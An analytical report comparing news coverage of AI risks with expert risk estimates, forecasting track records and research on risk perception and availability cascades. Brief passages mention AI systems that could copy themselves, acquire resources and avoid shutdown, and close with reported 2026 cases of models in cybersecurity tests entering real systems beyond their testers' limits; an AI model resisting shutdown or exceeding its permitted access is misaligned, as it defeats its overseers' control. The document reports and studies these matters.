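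The shortfall in coverage is probably larger than AI system safety's rank suggests, because the domain's 20% share includes stories about chatbots inventing legal cases and self-driving cars misreading road signs. In the 27-country study, existential risk, including loss of control, made up about 7% of articles that reported harms. If the American articles had a similar mix, about a third of the domain's coverage concerned the kind of danger that led experts to rank it first. The two studies used different categories, so this is only a rough guide.

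GPT-4o classified the 36,793 summaries using definitions of the individual risks, but Allaham and colleagues published totals only for the seven domains. Sorting the same summaries into all 24 risks would allow a far better comparison with the Delphi study and show how much of the agreement on misuse comes from scams.

### Would other choices change the result?

The United States supplied most of the articles, but its result isn't unusual. The next table shows the same calculation for each country in the news study.

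| Country | Most reported domain | News rank of AI system safety | Correlation by highest risk | Correlation by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Socioeconomic | 4 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| United Kingdom | Misuse | 4 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| India | Misuse | 6 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Australia | Misuse | 6 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Israel | Misuse | 4 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| South Africa | Socioeconomic | 5 | 0.46 | 0.75 |

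Every correlation is positive, and AI system safety never ranks above fourth in the news. The correlations for India and Australia are lower mainly because their outlets rank it sixth. Some ranks depend on small numbers of articles, such as South Africa's 39 about misinformation and 38 about AI system safety. The six countries' results are not independent confirmations, because they all use the same expert ranking.

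Other choices matter more than the country. Each row of the next table changes one part of the calculation for the United States.

| Change | Correlation by highest risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| Use the experts' estimates with mitigations | 0.75 |
| Count dangerous capabilities as misuse | 0.75 |
| Rank domains by experts' top concerns | 0.74 |
| Divide news coverage by the number of risks in each domain | −0.04 |

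Assuming mitigations, the experts gave the highest-rated risk in each of the AI system safety, misuse and socioeconomic domains a 12% chance of causing catastrophe. AI system safety no longer ranks first alone, so its fourth place in the news seems closer to the experts' ranking. The experts thought that reasonable precautions would greatly reduce the dangers from AI's capabilities. A journalist who expected governments and companies to take such precautions would have had less reason to put the subject first. The business-as-usual estimates are still the fairer comparison for articles written before 2025, since journalists could not presume future laws.

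The second change concerns the overlap between "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", which the taxonomy puts in different domains. GPT-4o had to assign each harm to a single domain, so it may well have put a story about a terrorist using a chatbot under misuse. Experts thinking of the same attack could have raised their estimates for both risks. Without dangerous capabilities, the leading risk in AI system safety would be misalignment, at about 17%, and the domain would drop to third place among experts. Part of the domain's apparent neglect may therefore come from the two rankings classifying the same harm differently.

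The third change uses a separate question, in which all 272 experts could choose up to three risks that concerned them most. About 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 24% power centralisation and 22% disinformation. Dangerous capabilities tied with the loss of a shared reality, just below 22%. This ranking is closer to the news ranking than the probability ranking is. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the prominence of risks outside the experts' own fields may have influenced these choices, since experts rated probabilities only within their own fields. They add that experts may have considered harms that the severity scale missed.

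The last change weakens the main result the most. The taxonomy divides AI system safety and socioeconomic harm into six risks each, but misinformation, privacy and human–computer interaction into two each. A domain with six risks has more ways to appear in an article and more chances to contain one that experts rate highly. Ranking the domains by their number of risks gives a correlation of 0.80 with American news, higher than either expert ranking does. Some of the agreement between journalists and experts may therefore come from how the taxonomy divides the subject.

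Dividing each domain's article count by its number of risks removes this advantage from the news ranking. Misuse then comes first, with 828 articles per risk, followed by misinformation with 780. AI system safety comes last with 267. The correlation with the experts' highest-rated risks falls to about zero, and the correlation with their averages to 0.11.

This adjustment is probably too harsh. An article that reports two risks from the same domain counts only once, so division makes the large domains look more neglected than they are. Some of AI system safety's six risks, such as the welfare of AI systems, may also deserve few articles. But the data don't show that the unadjusted version is right either. In every test, AI system safety got no more attention than the experts' ranking would suggest, and usually less. How much less depends on choices that can't be settled from either study.

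### The gap in dates

The news sample ends in October 2024, eleven months before the Delphi study began, and the midpoints of the two are more than two years apart. Some of the experts' concern may come from systems that did not exist when the articles appeared. For example, one Delphi expert based a forecast on what AI agents that work on their own for hours would be able to do by 2030. Journalists in 2022 could not have written about such agents.

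The comparison therefore doesn't show that reporters ignored expert opinion at the time. Testing that would require a similar panel from 2022 or 2023, but the older surveys used different categories and covered much larger catastrophes. If experts then considered dangerous capabilities less likely to cause a catastrophe within five years, the gap was smaller than the table suggests.

Later news would probably match the expert ranking better. Reports of AI-generated discrimination fell in 2025, and even a small drop in discrimination's share of coverage would put AI system safety third in the United States and raise the correlation to 0.75. If the extinction stories of September 2026 made AI system safety the most covered domain and the other domains kept their order, the correlation for that month would be 0.86. But experts may also have changed their minds since 2025, so if new articles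 were compared with the old estimates, the estimates might be out of date instead of the news.

### Why recorded incidents are not an independent check

A third column in the comparison could show how many AI incidents have caused harm in each domain. These counts might help decide between the journalists' ranking and the experts'. If a risk had frequent news coverage and a high count, journalists would seem to be following events, even when experts ranked the risk lower.

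The best-known counts of AI incidents come largely from journalists. Allaham and colleagues note that many of the sources in the AI Incident Database are newspaper articles, and the OECD builds its monitor from news reports. An incident that no journalist discovers will usually be missing from both the news and the database. News coverage and incident counts should therefore correlate strongly even if journalists have a very distorted view of AI's harms.

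If lending software unfairly rejected 10,000 people and journalists uncovered one case in a thousand, the database would contain 10 unfair rejections. If scammers used AI to impersonate 200 celebrities and journalists reported half of those cases, it would contain 100 impersonations. Impersonations would then appear ten times as common as unfair rejections, when in fact the rejections were fifty times as common. One of the Delphi experts pointed out that a person who is refused a loan is affected by someone else's use of the AI system and is not a user of it. Many such people never learn that software was involved, so they can't tell a reporter about it.

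The AI Incident Database counts each event once, so a crash that 200 outlets cover counts no more than one that a single local paper covers. This corrects one distortion, but it can't recover events that nobody reported, which matter most for an independent check.

The news sample also depends partly on the database. Allaham and colleagues drew nine search terms from it, using 2,724 articles about 529 incidents, and those terms helped determine which articles entered the sample. Nine terms probably didn't change the shares much, but they are another reason not to treat the two sources as independent.

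Even a complete record of incidents would be of little use for estimating the risk of catastrophes. It would rank the domains by how often harm has already occurred, so fraud and misinformation would probably come near the top. An AI-assisted pandemic would not appear in the record until one happened. A low count for dangerous capabilities is therefore compatible with the experts' estimate of 21.5% for the next five years.

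Incident databases are better suited to checking what companies say about their own products than to checking news coverage. Companies have good reasons to keep failures quiet, and Allaham and colleagues stress that journalists are structurally independent of them. To check the journalists, researchers would need records from other sources, such as police complaints, insurance claims or hospital safety reports. These records have gaps too, because victims often don't report crimes and official forms may not record whether AI was involved, but those gaps wouldn't depend on what editors considered newsworthy.

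## How far can the expert estimates be trusted?

Expert panels are a reasonable guide to which AI dangers specialists take most seriously, but they can't tell us whether a particular catastrophe has a 2% or a 20% chance. A disagreement between a panel and the news therefore doesn't by itself show which is right. If experts overrate dangerous capabilities, for example, the newspapers that wrote little about them were closer to the truth than the panel. LEAP and the Delphi study also seem to contradict each other.

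### A consistency check

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP medians imply roughly a 16% chance (0.62 × 0.25) that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave a higher probability, 21.5%, to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030, even though the death threshold was more than a million.

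Any event that kills a million people also kills at least 50, so a death toll of at least a million can't be more likely than a death toll of at least 50. If both panels had been estimating deaths, at least one would have to be wrong.

LEAP's other answers suggest how wrong the Delphi figure is. Its experts put the chance of losing over a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1% if AI progresses rapidly and 0.08% if it progresses slowly. If the probability falls by the same factor each time the death toll grows tenfold, from 50 deaths to 800 million, the chance of an event that kills a million people would be about 3% with rapid progress and 0.7% with slow progress. The Delphi figure is 7 to 32 times as high as these estimates.

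Much of this gap probably comes from harms other than deaths. LEAP asked about a single event, while the Delphi experts could add up five years of financial losses and count harm in eight areas besides deaths and money. For infrastructure, the scale's example of catastrophe was several countries without power, so a blackout across two neighbouring countries could arguably qualify even if nobody died. LEAP would count that blackout only if it killed 50 people or cost $100 billion.

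The panels also differ. All but three of the Delphi experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years, while LEAP includes economists and computer scientists who may never have worked on it. LEAP reports medians, and the Delphi study reports means. If 100 of the 120 Delphi experts who rated dangerous capabilities had said 15.5% and the other 20 had said about 52%, the mean would be 21.5% but the median would be 15.5%.

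LEAP's 16% is approximate because it multiplies two medians. Imagine three experts who give the event a 30%, 62% and 90% chance by 2050. They put the chance that it comes by 2031, if it comes at all, at 5%, 25% and 60%, in some order. The medians are 62% and 25% whatever the order, but the median of the experts' implied chances for 2031 depends on who gives which answer.

| Who gives the 60% | Expert A (30% by 2050) | Expert B (62%) | Expert C (90%) | Median | Mean |
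|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert C | 1.5% | 15.5% | 54% | 15.5% | 23.7% |
| Expert B | 7.5% | 37.2% | 4.5% | 7.5% | 16.4% |
| Expert A | 18% | 3.1% | 22.5% | 18% | 14.5% |

If the most worried expert also expects the event soonest, which seems natural, the mean is higher than the Delphi study's 21.5%. Both panels can therefore be reporting their members' beliefs accurately, but only if the 21.5% is a broad measure of very serious harm. The figure is a poor estimate of the chance that AI will kill a million people by 2030.

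### Who answers, and on what scale

Saeri and colleagues contacted 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other 109 participants, 40% of the panel, came through professional networks or a public form on which people could nominate themselves. All participants had to pass the same screening questions, but people who worry about AI have more reason to volunteer. Saeri and colleagues accept that their panel may be more concerned than experts in general. The panel was also 79% European or North American.

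Participants decided for themselves which risks they were qualified to rate. The average participant claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24, so few were narrow specialists. Even so, a person who thinks AI-designed viruses are a fantasy is unlikely to spend years studying them. The people who do study them may overrate the danger, or they may have learned something that outsiders don't know. Nobody can tell from the ratings alone how much of a specialist's concern is bias and how much is knowledge.

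If self-selection raised every group's risk estimates equally, the order of the risks would stay the same, and so would the rank correlations with news coverage. But if people who study weapons overstated the danger by a factor of two and people who study discrimination did not, newspapers would seem to neglect weapons even if they had covered both risks in proportion to the danger.

The answer format may also have raised the estimates. Someone with no idea how to divide 100 points among the five levels of severity might put 20 on each, and the panel's highest estimates, for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, are close to 20%. Tiny probabilities are also hard to express this way, because the smallest answer above zero in whole points is 1%, more than ten times LEAP's 0.08%.

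This looks most like a problem at the low end of the ranking. Even assuming mitigations, experts on average gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, including toxic content and AI systems that work less well for some groups than for others. It is hard to believe that each of these has a 1-in-20 chance of doing harm comparable to a million deaths within five years. One expert on toxic content wrote that it was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and gave that outcome only a small probability. But a risk averages 5% if a quarter of its raters spread their points evenly and the rest put nothing on "catastrophic".

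The examples in the scale influenced how experts reasoned. One expert rating discrimination and another rating scams both used a limit of $20 billion a year. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the scale could push some risks above or below the 10% line.

The scale also didn't specify what to compare the harm with. The expert who described the biased kidney formula asked whether to count all the harm an AI system does or only the harm beyond what would happen without it. The alternative to the formula might be an expensive blood test that some patients' insurance doesn't cover. Counting all the harm gives a higher figure, so two experts who agreed on every fact could still give different estimates.

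The Delphi rounds should have corrected misunderstandings of this kind. Between rounds, experts saw the comments, AI-written summaries and charts of the panel's answers. But the survey software pre-filled each person's earlier answers, so keeping an estimate took less effort than changing it.

These problems would matter less if experts could check their estimates against past cases. They can do this at least partly for cybercrime, but there is no such record for misalignment, dangerous capabilities or power centralisation, and Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about those risks. All three are near the top of the panel's ranking, so its most alarming estimates are among those with the fewest past cases to check against.

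### Experts read the news too

Comparing news coverage with expert opinion assumes that the attention a risk gets doesn't also influence the experts. The Delphi study gives some reason to doubt that assumption. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the whole panel's top concerns, but only 20th in the severity ratings by people who claimed expertise in it.

Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations, salience and harms missing from the severity scale, and both fit overreliance. Stories about people who become attached to a chatbot are vivid, and reports of users harming themselves through chatbots were becoming more common. None of the scale's ten areas of harm covers loneliness or the loss of skills, so a person could reasonably worry about overreliance and still give it a low rating.

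Similarly, disinformation and the loss of a shared reality were both among the five most common concerns, but neither was among the five most severe risks. One participant chose misinformation and AI-enabled scams partly because they are "unfolding right now". That is a sensible reason for concern, but editors choose stories the same way, and this approach favours visible harms over ones that haven't happened yet.

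At least one expert cited a Reuters investigation of Meta's chatbots when arguing that the arts and recreation sector was at very high risk from toxic content. Experts should change their minds when reporters uncover something important. But some of the agreement between the two rankings may then come from experts reading the news, which would make that agreement weaker evidence that either ranking is right.

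Saeri's team has published its data, so researchers could test the salience explanation by comparing the 111 people who claimed expertise in overreliance with the 161 who did not. If most of the people who chose overreliance as a top concern had not claimed that expertise, salience would be the better explanation.

### A disagreement that discussion did not settle

Discussion hardly brought estimates together in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration, where eleven worried participants and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks discussing AI risk. The worried group's median for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. This suggests that estimates don't differ only because some people know more than others.

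The organisers had picked people who disagreed, so the size of the gap between them can't be generalised to experts as a whole. The fact that the gap persisted through discussion is more informative. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Ezra Karger said he saw no evidence that even 1,000 hours of discussion would have made the participants agree.

The sceptics and the worried group disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, and how well society would respond. They also disagreed about whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI. These disagreements reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group pointed out that the arrival of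 humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents, and expected a more intelligent successor to be just as dangerous to us.

Both groups said they would change their estimates if an independent evaluator found, by 2030, that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics thought such a finding had about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, which would still be far below the other group's.

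Growing public attention to AI risk explained some of the small change in estimates. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said one reason was that policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. An estimate of catastrophe is partly a forecast of how people will react to warnings, including warnings based on such estimates, so a high estimate that prompts effective precautions will later look like a false alarm.

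The two final medians differ by a factor of 167, which makes any average of them arbitrary. The arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric mean, which forecasters often use when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, is 1.5%. The median of a panel drawn from both groups would depend entirely on recruitment. If six of eleven members came from the worried group, the median would be about 20%, and replacing one of them with a sceptic would reduce it to about 0.12%. Real panels include many people with views in between, so their medians are more stable, but they still depend on how many people of each outlook agreed to take part.

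### How forecasters have scored so far

Forecasters' accuracy can be measured on shorter-term questions. Of the 172 questions in the 2022 XPT, 38 now have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that participants underestimated AI, and that superforecasters did so more than specialists. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

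| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Specialists thought each outcome was two to four times as likely as superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, together they would favour the specialists' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But a single surprise, the rapid improvement of large language models, explains most of these outcomes, so the evidence is much weaker than that.

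Across all the resolved questions, specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Specialists did worse on some climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Specialists expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and hydrogen, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report about an AI forecasting system, summarises earlier research as showing that experts are often poor forecasters in their own field. The XPT doesn't show that specialists are worse than superforecasters overall, but it gives no reason to prefer them on every subject.

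The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a good reason to quote a panel's median instead of one famous person's p(doom). But there was no sign that even the median was more accurate than a simple extension of the current trend.

Newer forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI had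 reached 94% by September.

Researchers in the field made even larger mistakes about mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, whose median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

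Todd chose which forecasts to review, and many concern mathematics and coding, where AI has advanced especially fast. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, found more accurate forecasts in another survey. The respondents' median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. They expected 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, where AI scored 72.6%, and were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The Cybench error is the most worrying because both LEAP and the Delphi panel rank cyberattacks among the leading causes of disaster.

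Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, will arrive have also changed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that researchers' median date moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. The researchers may have learned from AI's progress or kept up an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The review suggests that surveying the same people repeatedly, as LEAP does, could help distinguish between these explanations.

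### From capabilities to catastrophe

Forecasting AI progress more accurately doesn't necessarily make someone a better judge of the risk of catastrophe. The chance of an AI catastrophe by a given date is the chance that sufficiently dangerous AI exists by then, multiplied by the chance that, if it does, it leads to catastrophe by that date. Benchmark results test forecasts of how soon such AI will arrive, but they provide little evidence about what people and AI systems will do with it.

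Errors about timing still matter. LEAP's median estimates for the loss of a tenth of humanity by 2100 are 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. By these figures, someone who gives slow progress an 80% chance and rapid progress a 20% chance should estimate 3.6%. If recent results persuade that person to reverse the two weights, the estimate more than doubles, to 8.4%. That change is still much smaller than the gap in the adversarial collaboration, where the two groups disagreed by a factor of 167 even though both expected very powerful AI to exist by 2100.

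In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had crossed a critical capability threshold for biological weapons early that year. Most of the experts in its biosecurity study had not expected this until 2030. Anyone who trusts their reasoning should now put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic closer to 1.5%, their estimate if AI crossed the threshold, than to their baseline of 0.3%. But their mistake about the date doesn't show whether 1.5% was too high or too low. Checking that would require evidence on how often people with AI help try to cause an epidemic, and how often they succeed.

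Fast progress weakens one of the sceptics' arguments, that the world usually changes slowly. But forecasters who expected AI's effects outside the laboratory to come slowly have been right so far. Todd notes that he and most others predicted no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none. For disasters that depend on widespread use of AI, such as power grid failures, this record may be more relevant than the benchmarks. It is less reassuring about a bioweapon, because one attacker with one capable system might be enough.

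Few forecasts about AI harms have resolved, and the easy ones prove little, because someone who never expects a disaster will score well until one happens. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) asked whether such an attack would happen before 2025. The final estimate from 132 forecasters was 0.4%, and the question resolved as "no". The XPT also had many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen, and the Forecasting Research Institute says they helped a rule that always predicts no change to score well.

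A few more years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence about which estimates are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe by 2030 a 20% chance and another gives it 2%. If none happens, the lower estimate is favored by only 0.98 to 0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. A reader who started out undecided between the two should then be only 55% confident that the lower estimate was the better one.

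## Why does attention depart from probability, and what does that do to public concern?

Newspapers mostly report events, and the most common dangers rarely produce events that seem new. This explains much of the gap between how much coverage a danger gets and how probable it is. Researchers measured that gap for ordinary causes of death long before AI became a worry. It is less clear that the gap makes readers misjudge probabilities. News seems to affect which problems people care about, but in the largest experiments on AI, headlines about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about present harms.

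### What people die from and what they read about

Causes of death make a good test because official statistics show how common each one is, while nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked students in Oregon how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. They also counted the deaths that a local newspaper reported on 184 days of 1975. They first told one group of students that road accidents kill about 50,000 people a year. The table shows that group's average estimates for seven other causes.

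| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Students' estimate | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 49 |

The newspaper reported almost ten times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common. It reported 36 deaths from tornadoes and none from diabetes, even though diabetes killed over 400 times as many people as tornadoes did. The students thought homicide was nearly as common as stroke, which killed eleven times as many people.

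The students' estimate for homicide was less than half the true figure, even though these results are often summarized as showing that people overestimate dramatic dangers. The students overestimated most rare causes of death and underestimated most common ones, so their estimates covered too narrow a range. Lichtenstein and colleagues called homicide overestimated because the students' estimate was 2.1 times what this pattern predicted. Their estimate for diabetes was only a third of the predicted figure.

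Better-informed people made similar mistakes. Only 23% of 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, knew that strokes kill more people than all accidents combined. In a later experiment, the researchers told participants what probably caused such errors, but the participants still could not correct them.

Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic published a companion study of newspapers in 1979. *Charting Death* quotes their finding that newspapers ran about three times as many articles about homicide as about all diseases, and that the homicide articles tended to be more than twice as long. According to the same quotation, diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicide. The 1,000 is probably a misprint for 100, since the death rates that Lichtenstein's team used give a ratio of about 92.

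News coverage is still out of proportion to deaths. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared American deaths in 2023 with articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of deaths from the 15 causes studied but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism together received more than half. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times its share. The terrorism ratio is so high because terrorism killed only 16 people in the United States that year.

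The three outlets' coverage differed much less from one another's than from the death statistics, so political leaning explains little of the gap. Earlier coverage shows a similar pattern. Media Bias Detector's *Death in the news* examined 14 risks in articles from several major American publishers between 1999 and 2020, and found far more coverage of sensational risks than of chronic illnesses.

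Comparing coverage with worldwide rather than American deaths would not close the gap, though it may be a better comparison for newspapers that cover the whole world. Terrorism caused only 0.06% of deaths worldwide in 2016, according to an earlier analysis on Nieman Lab.

### Should coverage match the statistics?

Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day. A newspaper that covered causes of death in proportion to their toll would print much the same headline each morning, and its readers would learn nothing new after the first. Our World in Data accepts this as a defence of disproportionate coverage and admits that its own articles don't match the size of the world's problems either. Publishers also need readers, who prefer stories about particular people.

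The defence works well for any single day's news, but less well over years. If newspapers leave out whatever changes slowly, readers miss progress as well as danger. In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said that crime had risen over the previous year, although crime has fallen a lot over that period. Heart disease and childhood cancer have become much less deadly, which is also newsworthy, but the change did not happen on any single day.

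The same habit helps explain which AI dangers get attention. A frightening subject is not enough to attract journalists, since extinction remained a minor topic from 2022 to 2024. A warning that AI could kill everyone was hard to report a second time, because nothing had happened since the first. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 gave journalists an event, with a named person and a date. Data centres' growing use of electricity and water is a real problem, but it grows gradually, and environmental harm got even less coverage than extinction.

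How much coverage a danger gets is weak evidence of how likely journalists think it is, because they may be choosing stories based on what has changed since the day before.

### Do readers take over the distortion?

The usual explanation for people's errors is the availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. People judge how common something is by how easily they can recall or imagine examples. A murder on the front page is easier to recall than a stranger's diabetes, so murder seems more common than it is.

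Lichtenstein and colleagues found some support for this. The number of deaths reported in the newspaper predicted the students' errors better than any of the seven other measures they tried, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.56 in the two groups of students. But the best predictor of the estimates themselves was personal experience, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.88. The researchers measured experience by asking another 61 people whether a close friend or relative, someone else they knew, or nobody they knew had died of each cause.

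Later research has strengthened the case that personal experience shapes people's estimates of risk, and weakened the case that newspapers do. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the American data together with a German study of 45 people and a Swiss study of 85. He sorted causes of death into dramatic and undramatic ones, then compared each cause's rank in the media and in people's estimates with its true rank.

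In the combined data, the media exaggerated dramatic causes of death, with a Bayes factor above 2,400, meaning the data fit this hypothesis over 2,400 times better than its rival. But the errors in people's estimates were similar for dramatic and undramatic causes, and the data favoured "no difference" by about 7 to 1. Deaths among friends, relatives and acquaintances predicted the estimates even after allowing for the true death rates, with a Bayes factor of about 120.

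Pachur concluded that people can discount examples they know only from the media. The evidence is thin, since he took part in both of the newer studies, and people can rank causes of death correctly while still making large errors in the absolute numbers. But he also found eight datasets that had people's estimates but no media counts, and most of those showed no special exaggeration of dramatic causes either. The textbook claim that news coverage distorts people's judgments about causes of death relies heavily on one experiment from the 1970s.

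This reassuring result may not hold for AI. Someone estimating deaths from asthma can think of people they know, but nobody knows a person who died in an AI catastrophe, so people have to rely on news, films and their own imagination. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligent AI are easy to tell because writers have already produced vivid ones, and warned that this doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk. Conversely, a slow loss of political freedom may seem unlikely mainly because it is hard to picture as a single scene.

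There is no sign so far that the public systematically overestimates the likelihood of AI disasters. In the LEAP survey, conducted before extinction became headline news, the public thought a disaster smaller than extinction was less likely than experts did.

### Fear and importance are not estimates

People can judge a probability correctly and still fear one danger more than another. In his 1987 article *Perception of Risk*, Paul Slovic summarised surveys in which people rated many hazards on qualities such as how voluntary, familiar or deadly they were. Two factors accounted for most of the differences between hazards. One was dread, which combined a lack of control, fatal consequences and the potential to kill many people at once. The other was unfamiliarity, which was high for hazards that were new, invisible or slow to show their effects.

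Nuclear power scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Dread mattered more, and the more dread a hazard inspired, the more people wanted it strictly regulated. Experts' judgments of risk followed expected deaths more closely. An AI that escapes human control would also seem to score high on both, so people may want action against it even if they think it improbable. A person can reasonably care more about a danger she can't avoid, or one that would leave no survivors to rebuild, than about car accidents expected to kill as many people.

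News coverage can also affect how important a problem seems. Researchers call this agenda-setting, after a study Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published in 1972. They interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign, and compared the issues those voters considered most important with the issues the news emphasised. The correlation was above 0.9, but that alone can't show who influenced whom, because editors also choose subjects they think voters care about.

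The same problem affects a survey that Our World in Data cites. A third of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their families, compared with a tenth of those who rarely did. The news may have caused the worry, but people in dangerous neighbourhoods have good reasons both to worry and to follow crime news.

Pachur stresses that his results don't contradict agenda-setting, because he studied estimates of frequency, not concern. He describes the evidence on news and perceived risk as mixed. One study found that Americans' and Hungarians' fears differed in roughly the same way as their countries' media coverage. Another followed people over time and found no link between changes in coverage and changes in perceived risk.

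### How alarm spreads

A single frightening event can set off a much larger reaction if people take their opinions from one another. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, call this an availability cascade. The more often people express a belief in public, the more plausible it seems, and the more people then express it. Kuran and Sunstein distinguish informational cascades, in which people who know little about a subject adopt the apparent beliefs of others, from reputational cascades, in which people say what they think will win approval, whatever they believe.

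An informational cascade can form even when everyone reasons sensibly. Suppose a danger is as likely to be real as not, and each person has a private hint about it that is right 70% of the time. The first two people both say that the danger is real. The third person's hint suggests that it isn't, but two hints outweigh one, so she calculates a 70% chance that the danger is real and agrees with them.

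Everyone after her is in the same position, so they all agree, whatever their own hints suggest. A thousand people may then hold an opinion that rests on only two hints. If the danger is not real, the first two hints have a 9% chance of both being wrong and starting a false alarm.

This is one reason to treat the 169 million views of Coxon's announcement differently from Evan Hubinger's public support for it. Hubinger works on AI safety at the company Coxon left and has evidence of his own. Most people who passed the story on had none, so we learn very little about the risk from how many of them there were.

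Reputational cascades are harder to detect, because people don't announce that they are hiding their opinions. Kuran and Sunstein note that such cascades can be local, confined to a circle of activists or a profession. Someone might keep quiet about a low estimate if their colleagues admire gloomy ones, or about a high estimate if their colleagues laugh at those. Either way, the opinions journalists hear will be more uniform than the ones people hold.

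Kuran and Sunstein also describe "availability entrepreneurs", people who try to start a cascade by drawing attention to particular cases. The term applies whatever their motives and whether or not they are right. Environmental groups publicised the chemical waste under Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, and businesses that want fewer lawsuits publicise unusually large damages awards. Kuran and Sunstein consider Love Canal a costly error, but they say that such campaigns often do good by getting people to discuss problems they had long ignored. Their examples of cascades include the American civil rights movement as well as McCarthyism. A danger that people come to fear through a cascade may therefore be real, but the amount of agreement about it is poor evidence that it is.

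### When should a frightening story change an estimate?

Sometimes news ought to make people more worried. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the danger is real ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

Suppose a reader puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5%. She then learns of an event that is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. She would be right to almost double her estimate, because her odds rise from 1:19 to 2:19, which is a probability of 2/21, or about 9.5%.

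Suppose she then reads ten articles about the event. They all report the same evidence, so her estimate should stay at 9.5%. If she doubled the odds for each article, she would reach 1,024:19, or 98%. People who judge probability by how easily examples come to mind make a similar error, because ten articles make an event much easier to remember but add no evidence.

Another test is whether quiet periods lower the estimate. Suppose the reader thinks such an event has a 40% chance in a given year if the danger is real, and a 20% chance if it is not. If a year passes without one, her estimate that the danger is real should fall from 5% to 3.8%. Someone whose estimate rises after every bad story but never falls in a quiet year is responding to coverage rather than evidence, which is an easy mistake because newspapers don't report that nothing happened.

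In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that models in cybersecurity tests had entered real computer systems outside the tests. How much this should worry people depends on which claim they are considering. The incidents are close to proof that AI systems can go beyond the limits their testers intended and that companies' precautions can fail.

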